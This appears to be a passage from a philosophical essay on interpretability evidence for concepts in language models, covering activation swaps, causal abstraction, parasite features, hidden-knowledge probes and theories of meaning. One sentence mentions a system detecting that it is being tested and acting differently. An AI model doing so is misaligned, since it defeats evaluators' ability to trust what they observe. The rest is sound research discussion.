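One possible answer is that a feature represents whatever normally activates it. This explains what was wrong with the label for "papers", and it fits the way researchers find features. However, it can't distinguish *square* from *four-sided figure with four axes of symmetry*. Every figure gets the same label under both descriptions, so a probe for one would be identical to a probe for the other. It also makes mistakes hard to explain. If descriptions of slightly crooked tiles also activate the feature, then it represents both squares and slightly crooked tiles, and its response to the tiles isn't a mistake. We could count only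 what activates the feature in normal conditions, but we would have to specify those conditions without assuming that the feature represents squares. Only text activates a feature in a text-only model, so we would also need a reason to say that the feature represents squares and not descriptions of them.

Another answer is that a feature represents whatever the model treats it as representing, which we learn from the feature's effects. This does better at separating the two concepts that fit the same figures. If the feature leads directly to conclusions about equal sides, and to conclusions about symmetry only after further steps, that is a reason to call it a feature for *square*. But effects alone can also mislead. When Claude was completing a rhyming couplet, the readings at the start of the second line included "fight", the rhyme it was going to use. That state helped produce the word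 "fight", but it could have done so because of the word's sound, even if it had no connection with fighting.

Requiring both, as Beckmann and Queloz do, is more promising. If a state responded only to squares and also guided the model's answers about fences and angles, it would be unlikely to do so by accident. It would also come close to the single ability that Evans had in mind. Someone who believes that concepts are mental representations could say that this combination of causes and effects makes the state a representation of *square*, much as Dummett held that use gives words their meaning.

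McDowell's objection would still apply, because we have to describe the feature's effects. If we say that the feature leads the model to conclude that the sides are equal, we are already treating the model as thinking about sides. If we say instead that the feature raises the probability of the token "equal" after certain other tokens, we have to explain why that amounts to a conclusion about anything. The first description is good enough for gathering evidence, but not for explaining what it is to have the concept.

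Considering both what activates a feature and how it affects the model's answers doesn't fully solve the problem of mistakes either. If a crooked tile activates the feature, and the model then works out everything else as it would for a square, the causes and effects agree whether the model mistook the tile for a square or has a looser concept that includes it. One way to distinguish these would be to add to the text that one angle measures 89 degrees. If the feature then became inactive and the model withdrew its earlier answer, that would be evidence of a mistake.

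## Changing a model's internal states to see what its behaviour depends on

An intervention changes an internal state of a network while it runs, so that researchers can see the effect on its output. The simplest kind turns a feature up or down. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When asked about its physical form, the model normally replied that it was an AI and had none. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model replied that it was the bridge.

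This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model says. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the feature, because the feature never gets near that level without intervention. A more precise method is to replace an activation with one that the same network produced for a different input. If we have a specific hypothesis about what information the activation carries, we can predict the output beforehand.

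### Swapping activations

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and we suspect that it adds the first two before it adds the third. As an algorithm, this is:

S = a + b
output = S + c.

We run the network on a base input of 2, 3, 4, which gives 9, and a source input of 6, 1, 5, which gives 12. In the algorithm, we take S from the source run, where it is 7, and put it into the base run, where it was 5, so the output becomes 7 + 4 = 11. In the network, we record the activation that we think holds S during the source run, put it in the same place during the base run, and let the network finish. If the network also outputs 11, it agrees with the algorithm on this swap.

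Since 11 isn't the right answer to either sum, the network can't have produced it by repeating one of its earlier answers. Other hypotheses about the activation also predict different outputs.

| What the swapped activation carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 |
| *a* | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| *b* | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| *c* | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |
| *a* + *b* | 7 + 4 = 11 |
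| *a* + *c* | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| *b* + *c* | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| The whole sum | 12 |

The swap would also give 11 if the activation carried *a* and *b* separately. To rule this out, we would have to check whether swapping part of the activation changes one number without the other.

One success might also be luck, so researchers try many swaps and calculate what they call interchange intervention accuracy:

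accuracy = swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps tried.

If the outputs match in 170 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 85%. We need to compare this with the accuracy an irrelevant activation would get. With the source input 1, 4, 7, for example, S is 5 again, so the algorithm's output stays at 9, and the network's output would also stay at 9 if the activation did nothing. If 40 of the 200 swaps were like this, an irrelevant activation would score 20%.

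The theory behind this method is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say what it is for a physical system, such as a brain or a network, to implement a computation. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. We need a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a translation ω from changes we could make in the network to changes in the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every change *i* that has a counterpart,

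τ(Run(L with change *i*)) = Run(H with change ω(*i*)).

That is, we get the same result whether we change the network and then translate, or translate the change and then make it in the algorithm. Strictly, a network either implements an algorithm or doesn't, but the accuracy measures how close it comes.

Causal abstraction seems able to distinguish Block's lookup machine from a system that computes its answers, which behavioural tests cannot do. A network that adds three numbers and a table of stored answers could give the same output for every input, but the table has no state for *a* + *b* that we could swap.

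### Finding the state to swap

A network can mix several quantities in one number. Suppose that an activation is two numbers, S + 2*c* and *c*, and that the rest of the network subtracts the second from the first. The base activation is (13, 4), which gives 9, and the source activation is (17, 5), which gives 12. If we swap only the first number, we get 17 − 4 = 13. According to the table, an output of 13 would mean that the first number carried *a*, which is wrong. To swap S alone, we have to convert both activations into S and *c*, replace the base's S with the source's, and convert back. This gives (15, 4) and an output of 11.

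The conversion is called an alignment map. The map in this example is linear, because it only adds and subtracts fixed multiples of the numbers. Researchers don't know the right map in advance, so they have a computer adjust one until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. They then test the map on further swaps.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation in one pair is the same as in the other. The answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Chimpanzees and children as young as two can succeed when they have symbols to help them. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. In earlier work on a network that had learned the task, researchers could not find this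 algorithm by matching its steps to groups of units, but they found it after applying a rotation, a linear map that turns the axes without stretching anything.

This is better evidence than a high score on the task or a successful probe, because the swap shows that the network's final answer depends on whether the first two objects match, in the way the algorithm requires. People who have the concept *same* still have to write the algorithm and decide what its output should be.

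### The board in an Othello network

In Othello, players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other, and flip any opposing discs they trap. A network can learn to predict moves from records of games without seeing a board. In 2023 Li and colleagues reported that a network trained on Othello games represented the board position nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite this result alongside a study from that year in which Nanda and colleagues took a linear approach to the same kind of network.

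Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on which concept we look for. A network might use two numbers, each 1 or 0, to record whether the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is Black. The disc is black if the numbers are equal, as in (1, 1) and (0, 0), and white if they differ, as in (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear probe for *black* would need to give positive totals for the black cases and negative totals for the white ones. But under any linear formula, the two black totals have the same sum as the two white totals, so no such probe can exist. A linear probe for *belongs to the player about to move* would succeed using the first number alone.

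A researcher who tested only for the concept *black* might conclude that the network had no simple representation of the board. She would be wrong, because a slightly different concept best describes the network's states. To check that description, she could change the state that records who owns a particular disc and see whether the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

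Even if it did, the result would concern only how the network predicts moves. When Vafa and colleagues taught Othello networks new tasks in 2025, one network tended to treat positions as alike if they allowed the same moves. A network could use a detailed representation of the board to find legal moves and still use it little when learning something else. Someone who took Evans's Generality Constraint as the standard would want evidence of both uses before saying that the network had the concept of a position.

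### From stored answers to a method

Networks can also change how they do a task while their answers to familiar questions stay the same. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered the best-known example after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. After a long period of apparently memorising its examples, the network suddenly began to answer new questions correctly. This change, called "grokking", usually comes with a drop in measures of the network's complexity, as if it had replaced a long list with something shorter. Nanda and colleagues were among those who investigated it in 2023.

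Addition on a clock face, or modular addition, is a good illustration of what such a change could involve. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A network could store the answers to all 144 sums. Alternatively, it could treat each number as an angle of 30 degrees per hour. Nine is then 270 degrees and five is 150, which makes 420, or one full turn and 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is two o'clock. A network can combine angles by multiplying and adding, because

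cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and there is a similar formula for the sine. This method works for sums the network has never seen.

Swapping internal states would distinguish a network that uses angles from one that stores each answer. If we replaced the state for 9 with the state for 3 in the network that uses angles, its answer to 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock should change from 2 to 8. Damage would also distinguish them, because a network that lost one stored answer would get one sum wrong, while a network that could no longer turn 5 into an angle would get every sum that includes a 5 wrong.

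Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding, and count the move from memorised facts to a compact method as the highest. The other two are having unified representations of things, such as the bridge, and connecting these to represent facts. Behavioural evidence is still useful in this case. Researchers noticed the change because the network started to answer new questions correctly. The internal evidence explains why it could do so, and might help researchers predict which further questions it will get right.

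### Gains and losses when models learn concepts

Evans expected patterns of learning and loss, such as losing all ten sentences about John at once, to reveal how a speaker's knowledge is organised. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, tracked gains and losses in language models as they learned new concepts. They took 1,000 ordinary concepts, such as *dog* and *love*, gave each an invented name, and wrote sentences stating facts about it. For example, a model might have to learn that something with an unfamiliar name can run. The test worded the facts differently, so memorising the sentences wasn't enough.

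The researchers trained four models on these sentences and then on biographies of invented people, which had nothing to do with the concepts. They recorded the raw score each model gave the right completion before any of this training (s₀), after it had learned the concepts (s₁) and after the biographies (s₂). For each concept, they calculated

learning = average of (s₁ − s₀) over its facts
forgetting = average of (s₁ − s₂) over its facts.

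Some concepts gained much more than others, and those that gained more also tended to lose more. This may be partly because s₁ counts towards both measures, so anything that happens to raise it raises both. But the losses were large. Among the fifth of concepts that GPT-2 Large had learned best, the average score was 21.3 before the biographies, and the average loss was 21.0.

Yao and colleagues also looked for a "circuit" for each concept in the models, meaning a small set of connections that preserves at least 70% of the model's performance on all the concept's facts together. In GPT-2 Large, the density of a concept's circuit had a correlation of 0.45 with how much the model learned and 0.46 with how much it forgot. For random sets of connections, both correlations were close to zero. In a separate experiment with recent real-world facts, GPT-2 Large was trained on the biographies and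 then retained only 2% of what it had learned before. It retained 12% when the researchers mixed in examples from a randomly chosen 1% of the concepts, and 22% when they chose the 1% by circuit density.

None of this tests Evans's prediction directly, because the scores are averages. Suppose a model's score on four facts about a concept falls by 10 points on average. It might have fallen by 10 points on every fact, which would suggest that the facts depend on a shared state. Or it might have fallen by 20 points on two facts and not at all on the other two, which looks more like losing entries from a list. The circuits don't settle this either, because the researchers searched for connections that served all of a concept's facts. A more informative test would be to find the connections for one fact, damage them, and see whether the model's score falls more on other facts about the same concept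 than on facts about unrelated concepts.

The results on learning several concepts together bear more directly on the question. When GPT-2 Large learned a concept alongside the 100 least related ones, it later gave the right completion an average probability of 76%, compared with 58% alongside the 100 most related. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain this, because the model still did 11.6 points worse with related concepts than with unrelated ones in a controlled version where the other concepts' answers shared no content words with the target's. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 showed almost no difference with 100 other concepts. With 20 closely matched ones, which it saw more often, the figures were 78% for the most related and 89% for the least. In the larger models, related concepts mainly slowed learning.

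Evans's imaginary speaker has a separate state for each word, so we would have no reason to expect learning about Harry to make learning about John harder. In these models, related concepts seem to compete for the same connections, and their circuits overlapped more consistently than those of unrelated concepts. So if a language model has a state for each concept, that state probably isn't a separate part that an injury could remove without affecting others. An injury to the state for *dog* would probably affect *wolf* too, so researchers would need to compare how much each ability declined instead of looking for some to vanish and others to remain intact.

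### Several explanations of one behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an algorithm found in a network is the only one that explains the network's behaviour, as researchers tend to assume. It used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several methods can compute this. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, then whether the second is true without the first, and accepts either. Only the first method has a step that detects whether both inputs are true.

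The researchers tested two candidate algorithms on this network and found that each matched it perfectly in more than one place. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with parts of the network that could compute the right answers on their own. They found many such parts, and a single part could have several consistent interpretations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related point about causal abstraction, that we can't tell from agreement under interventions alone where in the network each step of the algorithm takes place.

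Méloux and colleagues found conflicting explanations even though they deliberately kept the purpose and the standards fixed. This makes the conflict harder to dismiss as harmless than the difference between a biologist's and a physicist's explanations of why a bird flies, which serve different purposes. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control a network. Researchers who want a unique explanation could adopt stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

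The first suggestion is reasonable for an engineer, who can use whichever algorithm gives good predictions. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a system uses a particular concept, because the algorithms may differ in whether they include a step for that concept. However, the example is extreme. Two true-or-false inputs allow only four combinations, and so sixteen pairs of base and source. An algorithm for adding three numbers has to give correct predictions for far more swaps. But a large network also has far more places where a match might occur by chance.

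### When the mapping does the work

The alignment maps pose a more serious problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, practically any network that does a task counts as implementing any algorithm for it.

The example with three numbers shows why. Suppose the network adds *b* and *c* first and never computes *a* + *b*. Each input still produces its own activation, and an unrestricted map can label these activations however we like, provided no two get the same label. We label the activation for 2, 3, 4 as "S is 5, and *c* is 4", and the one for 6, 1, 5 as "S is 7, and *c* is 5". The swap then produces the label "S is 7, and *c* is 4", which we can assign to an activation that makes the network output 11. If we make suitable choices for every other swap, the network will score 100%. But the researcher's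 map now contains all the answers, as Block's table did.

The proof has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are, and every layer must keep different inputs distinct. For each possible output, every layer must have some state that would lead to it. The network must have enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps, and it must do the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are realistic for language models, with some exceptions.

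They then showed that a computer can find such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm first identifies whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Using a flexible map, itself a network with up to eight layers, the researchers matched this algorithm perfectly to models whose parameters were still random. They could also match it to trained models that were too small to learn the task. A model with random parameters can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the ability.

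A perfect score is therefore uninformative until we know which maps the researchers allowed. Saying that the network computes *a* + *b* means that *a* + *b* can be recovered from its internal states using some map of the allowed kind. How interesting this is depends on whether such maps find a sum the network has already computed or compute it themselves. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They argued that simple accounts of what it means for a physical system to implement a computation are trivial, because with enough freedom in matching physical states to computational ones, almost anything implements any computation.

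Geiger and colleagues accept that implementation is relative to a class of allowed maps, and many researchers allow only linear ones. They usually justify this by saying that later parts of a network can easily use linearly available information. Sutter and colleagues' results give this some support. As a model trained, its scores with linear maps rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task, whereas the eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the beginning. But they admit they can't turn this impression into an argument for linear maps, and linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

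The restriction to linear maps might also rule out genuine states. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and recorded each symbol's position in the size of an activation. A linear map can't pick out positions stored this way. They knew of no such state in a large language model that also affected the model's output. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some concepts in networks are encoded non-linearly.

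Another reply is that a good map should work for new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, it did badly, as we would expect from a map that had merely stored answers. Both groups think generalisation should play a larger part in judging these claims. But the same kind of map did generalise to unfamiliar sentences with familiar names, even in random models, so it matters how new the cases are. In another experiment, even the most flexible map did no better than about 50% for an algorithm that began by copying the first input. The researchers suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough, so a failure to find an algorithm can be as hard to interpret as a success.

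### Carrying the one

Restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't remove the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Parasite Features* when they looked for the school method of addition in Llama 3.1. In this method, we add the ones, carry a one if needed, and add it to the tens. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the model uses this method, replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change 91 to 81.

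Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a slightly more flexible linear map and could reliably produce the expected changes, but a closer look gave them reason to doubt that the model carries the one. One direction in the activations separated sums with a carry from sums without. A second direction, at right angles to the first, raised or lowered the answer by ten. The map linked the two, so that swapping the first moved the second. When the researchers removed both directions from the model, its accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model was hardly using either direction to add, though it isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

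A model can add correctly without carrying. To add 27 and 64, it might estimate that the sum is between 86 and 95, and separately work out that the last digit must be 1, because 7 and 4 make 11. Only 91 fits both. Its correct answers therefore wouldn't show which method it had used. Asking the model wouldn't reliably show this either, because explanations of addition usually describe carrying, and a model trained on them could give that explanation whatever it had done.

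The researchers use the term "parasite feature" for a connection like the one between the carry and the tens. They also created one deliberately, using a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which men take singular verbs and women take plural verbs, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They found a linear map that made a language model appear to implement this rule.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first, *g*, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second, *v*, produces a singular verb when it is negative and a plural one when it is positive. A sentence about a man has the activation (−1, −1) and a sentence about a woman has (1, −1), so both get singular verbs. Suppose we then use a map that converts these numbers into *g* and *v* − 2*g*. The man's sentence becomes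 (−1, 1) and the woman's becomes (1, −3). Replacing the first number in the man's sentence with the woman's gives (1, 1). Converting back gives *g* = 1 and *v* = 1 + 2 = 3, so the verb becomes plural. Gender therefore appears to control the verb, even though the network does not use *g* to choose it.

Researchers disagree about when such results should count against a map. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 about illusions that depend on directions with no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions isn't always a fault. But when the map has to join two things that the model keeps apart, there seems to be little reason to credit the model with the connection.

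A high score for swaps doesn't guarantee that the same internal state both responds to the right things and has the right effects, but researchers can check whether it does. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that the direction separating singular from plural subjects could also be the one that changed the verb. This is close to the standard Beckmann and Queloz proposed, which requires one state to do both.

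### Mistakes and exceptions

Suppose all these checks succeed, and we are confident that a network uses one of its states as the sum of *a* and *b*, except that for 8 and 9 the state behaves as if the sum were 16. Geiger and colleagues hold that a state represents something only if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state could misrepresent it. The result for 8 and 9 is a mistake if we judge the network against ordinary addition. But they point out that an algorithm with the exception built in would match the network better, and judged against that algorithm, the network hasn't made a mistake.

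This is Kripke's problem about plus and quus again. Better interventions won't remove it, because more swaps will only confirm the exception more precisely. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might still prefer ordinary addition, either because it is simpler and more likely to predict what the network does elsewhere, or because the larger system might treat 16 as an error and tend to correct it. The second reason is better evidence of a mistake, because a system that corrects its answer is treating one result as right and another as wrong.

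Beckmann and Queloz take another suggestion from Mollo and Millière (2025), that training gives internal states their functions. Training keeps the states that help a network do well, much as natural selection keeps hearts that pump blood, and a state has gone wrong when it fails to do what training selected it to do. For a network that learned from correct sums, this correctly counts 16 as a mistake, because training selected the state for adding. The suggestion is harder to apply to language models, because pretraining rewards them for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If enough people call slightly crooked tiles square, a state that responds to those tiles may be doing what training selected it to do.

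## When behavioural and internal evidence disagree

Behavioural and internal evidence about a model can disagree. The model can answer every question about a concept correctly by using a collection of special-purpose tricks, or answer wrongly even though its activations contain the information it needed.

### Right answers from a patchwork

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. They compare it to a huge committee whose members vary drastically in expertise and mostly work alone. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" favour sports in general, including football. Separately, the name favours "basketball" and counts against the alternatives. The model's answer combines these effects. Claude also adds numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with separate calculations of its last digits.

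Language models have room for many mechanisms, and their training does little to limit how many they develop. In a 2025 study that Beckmann and Queloz cite, Merullo and colleagues distinguished the parts of a model that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. When they removed the more specialised parts, the model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning was about as good as before.

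Beckmann and Queloz think that a model can have all three kinds of understanding they distinguish while using shortcuts for much of its work. But they argue that even broad success on tests can't show whether a model relies on a few general principles or many shortcuts, so such success doesn't justify the trust we would give a person with the same score. People use shortcuts too, but they can override them and look for simpler explanations.

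This argument seems stronger as a point about trust than about grasp. A shopkeeper who adds nine by adding ten and taking away one still has the concept *plus*. It would be more worrying if her tricks were unrelated, so that she could lose one without noticing that her answers had become inconsistent.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a case like this. Networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly. Their performance collapsed when researchers introduced unlikely but possible detours. The street map they reconstructed from the networks' predictions was full of streets that couldn't exist. In the same study, a network trained on random games of Othello passed similar tests, while one trained on championship games failed, probably because good players reach only a small part of the possible positions.

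The detours were a behavioural test. Good behaviour and a poor mechanism often seem to conflict only because the questions so far have been too easy.

### Answers that a model has but doesn't give

Shortcuts can also make a model fail at a task it has a sound mechanism for. According to Beckmann and Queloz, researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly follows the logical form of an argument. For example, it is valid to argue that if all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions (assuming there are any apples). But a model is less likely to accept this argument than a valid one about apples being fruit, because other mechanisms respond to how plausible the sentences are and outweigh the circuit. A tester who saw only the answers might conclude that the model hadn't grasped *all* and *some*.

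Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for something similar with facts. They asked whether three open models with seven to nine billion parameters knew more than they expressed. The test used about 1,700 questions about who someone's spouse was, who made a product, which record label an artist had, or who wrote a book. For each question, they did the following:

1. They sampled 1,000 answers from the model, in addition to the one it considered most likely word by word.
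2. They added the correct answer from their dataset if the model hadn't produced it.
3. Another language model compared every answer with the correct one and marked it right or wrong.
4. They scored all the answers in several ways and checked how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one.

The measure of knowledge for a question is

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

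Three of the scoring methods used only the model's output probabilities. The first used the probability of producing the answer, the second adjusted that probability for length, and the third used the probability of the model replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal method was a linear probe on the model's activations, trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

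One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. Gemma 2, a model from Google, gave these scores:

| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
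| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would usually have generated "BMW", and it never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet the probe ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones.

Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best other method (0.7 rather than 0.5, for example). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the sampled answers had always included the correct one.

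This is good evidence that a wrong answer, even one repeated a thousand times, doesn't prove that the information is missing. But some of the hidden knowledge does show in behaviour, because asking the model to check an answer always revealed more than measuring how likely it was to produce that answer. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as what an internal measure reveals beyond any measure based on the model's outputs, but they could try only three output-based measures, with one wording of each question. Better wording might have narrowed the gap further. They also didn't alter the activations, so we don't know whether the models use the information that the probe found.

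Dummett could accept most of this, because he counted potential as well as actual behaviour. If another prompt would make Gemma output "Volvo Buses", its knowledge can show in use. If no prompt ever would, he could say that the researchers had learned something from Gemma's activations that didn't count as Gemma's own knowledge, just as a doctor can learn a patient's blood group from a sample when the patient doesn't know it.

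The study has limited bearing on concepts. Someone can know what a manufacturer is without knowing who makes a particular bus, and a model might link two names without being able to reason about making things. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test related facts, such as whether a model that knows Paris is the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. For concepts, these connections matter most. If a model called a rhombus a square but a probe on its activations could distinguish the two, we would have reason to try other questions before concluding that the model lacked the concept. We would still need to test whether it could use the distinction to work out anything about the angles.

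### When internal evidence has to decide

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, imagines two models that learned from the same text but started with different random parameters. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates "door" with "slams" and the other because it associates "door" with "Benny". We could tell them apart from their behaviour alone, by asking what Anna slams or what Benny eats.

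Internal evidence becomes necessary when rival mechanisms would produce the same behaviour on every test anyone can run. Block's lookup machine is the extreme case. More realistically, the situations that would distinguish two mechanisms may be too rare for anyone to think of or too dangerous to set up. For example, a model might recognise squares reliably except under some odd combination of wording and coordinates. A tester could easily miss that combination, but a researcher who found the part of the network that responds to it would know what to try.

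Testers also need internal evidence when the answers may have been in the training data. They can write new questions, but with a concept as common as *square* they can hardly be sure that nothing similar appears among trillions of tokens. Behaviour sometimes hints at recall. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. This shows that familiar text helped, but not how the model got any particular answer. A researcher might remove the parts of a model that support recitation, as Merullo and colleagues did, and see whether it could still answer. If it could, recall would be a less likely explanation, though the researcher would have to check that the right parts had been removed.

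Behaviour is also an unreliable guide if a system can tell that someone is testing it and acts differently as a result.

Internal evidence is still scarce. Van Duijn and colleagues survey five capacities and conclude that behavioural evidence dominates everywhere. For language understanding, they rate the behavioural evidence as extensive, evidence about what activations encode as growing, and evidence about what models actually use as sparse. These ratings are their judgement, not a count of studies. Their conclusion also seems too strong for world models (a system's internal models of its surroundings), because they rate all three kinds of evidence there as growing.

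The shortage is worse for agents, which act through a harness. Van Duijn and colleagues list no evidence about whether acting through a harness affects a model's understanding of language, and for the other capacities they found almost no evidence about what happens inside agents as they work. Agents do have one advantage for testers, who can read any map or file of notes that an agent keeps outside the network.

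### What internal evidence leaves open

Even complete internal evidence would not settle which concept a state stands for when several fit the same figures, or whether its response to a crooked tile is a mistake. In Søgaard's example, we say the first model relies on the right association because we already know what slamming is. Gekhman and colleagues' probe likewise had to be trained on answers that someone had already labelled right or wrong.

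Beckmann and Queloz mention a view on which a concept's use can be correct or incorrect simply because other people can assess it. Language models plausibly meet this condition, since people correct them in training and afterwards. If the condition is sufficient, what makes an answer wrong is partly how people treat the model, which nobody will find in the activations. But the condition seems too easy to meet, since we also correct a slow clock without supposing that it has the concept of noon.

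Some philosophers would judge a system by the whole pattern of its behaviour. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a 2025 book in which Cappelen and Dever defend the "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with people. They argue that we make sense of chatbots by attributing many attitudes and abilities to them together. Suppose a chatbot denies that a figure is a square, explains that its angles are wrong, and changes its answer when the user corrects one of the corners. We can explain this by saying that it believed something about the angles and wanted to answer the question. No single answer has to prove that it has the concept *square*, just as no single remark has to prove this of a person.

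This is close to how McDowell thought we understand one another, and it has the advantage of using much more evidence than a test score. It can also accommodate failures. If a model accepts arguments only when their conclusions are plausible, the best overall account of its behaviour may be that it doesn't believe what we first thought it did. The approach is weakest when two mechanisms would always produce the same behaviour. Someone who interprets only behaviour would have to attribute the same beliefs to Block's machine as to Aunt Bertha.

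Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants to use the mechanisms as well. He argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be, or thinking it fairly likely. We explain what people do mainly in terms of these attitudes, and he expects them to be central for AI too. He challenges researchers to develop "thought logging" systems that record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time.

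A log of this kind would contain more than a list of active features. A feature for squares could be active when a model believes that a figure is square, doubts it, or is only repeating the user's question, and the log would have to distinguish these cases. It also isn't obvious whether Gemma's log should include the belief that Volvo Buses makes the B58, since Gemma had information that favoured this answer but regularly gave another. To decide, we would need to know what makes an internal state a belief with a particular content. Philosophers call a theory of this a psychosemantics, and Chalmers examines methods based on such theories alongside probes and autoencoders. So we couldn't use a thought log to answer Dummett's question about inner representations, because we would already need an answer to produce the log.

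### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge what she said false. If so, her intention helped determine what she said, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

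They think a speaker implicitly intends to say something, even without consciously planning it, if her thought of it explains her words. For Sita, that means having separate concepts for the animal and the sports equipment, one of which led her to speak. They argue that a language model has nothing comparable, partly because it represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whether the word means the animal or the equipment.

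That is true only where the word enters the network. Later layers change the list to reflect the context, as they do with "bank". If a model had one state for the animal and another for the equipment, and swapping them changed the rest of the sentence from being about wings to being about wickets, it would have something much like Sita's two concepts. Interventions could therefore provide evidence against one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main reasons for denying that models have intentions.

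Their more general argument is harder to answer. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same parameters and outputs. They conclude that the statistics of the training text, not its meaning, shape the model.

One reply is that some words get their meaning from their relations to other words. If a model always infers "A" and "B" from "A and B", and vice versa, perhaps its "and" means what ours does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an AND-gate, an electronic component that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, follows the same pattern. The pattern concerns statements only if A and B are already statements.

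Another reply appeals to the history of words. Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but she is still talking about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model can refer to Peano in the same way, because it too got the name from people who used it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a speaker must intend to use the name as those people did. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor.

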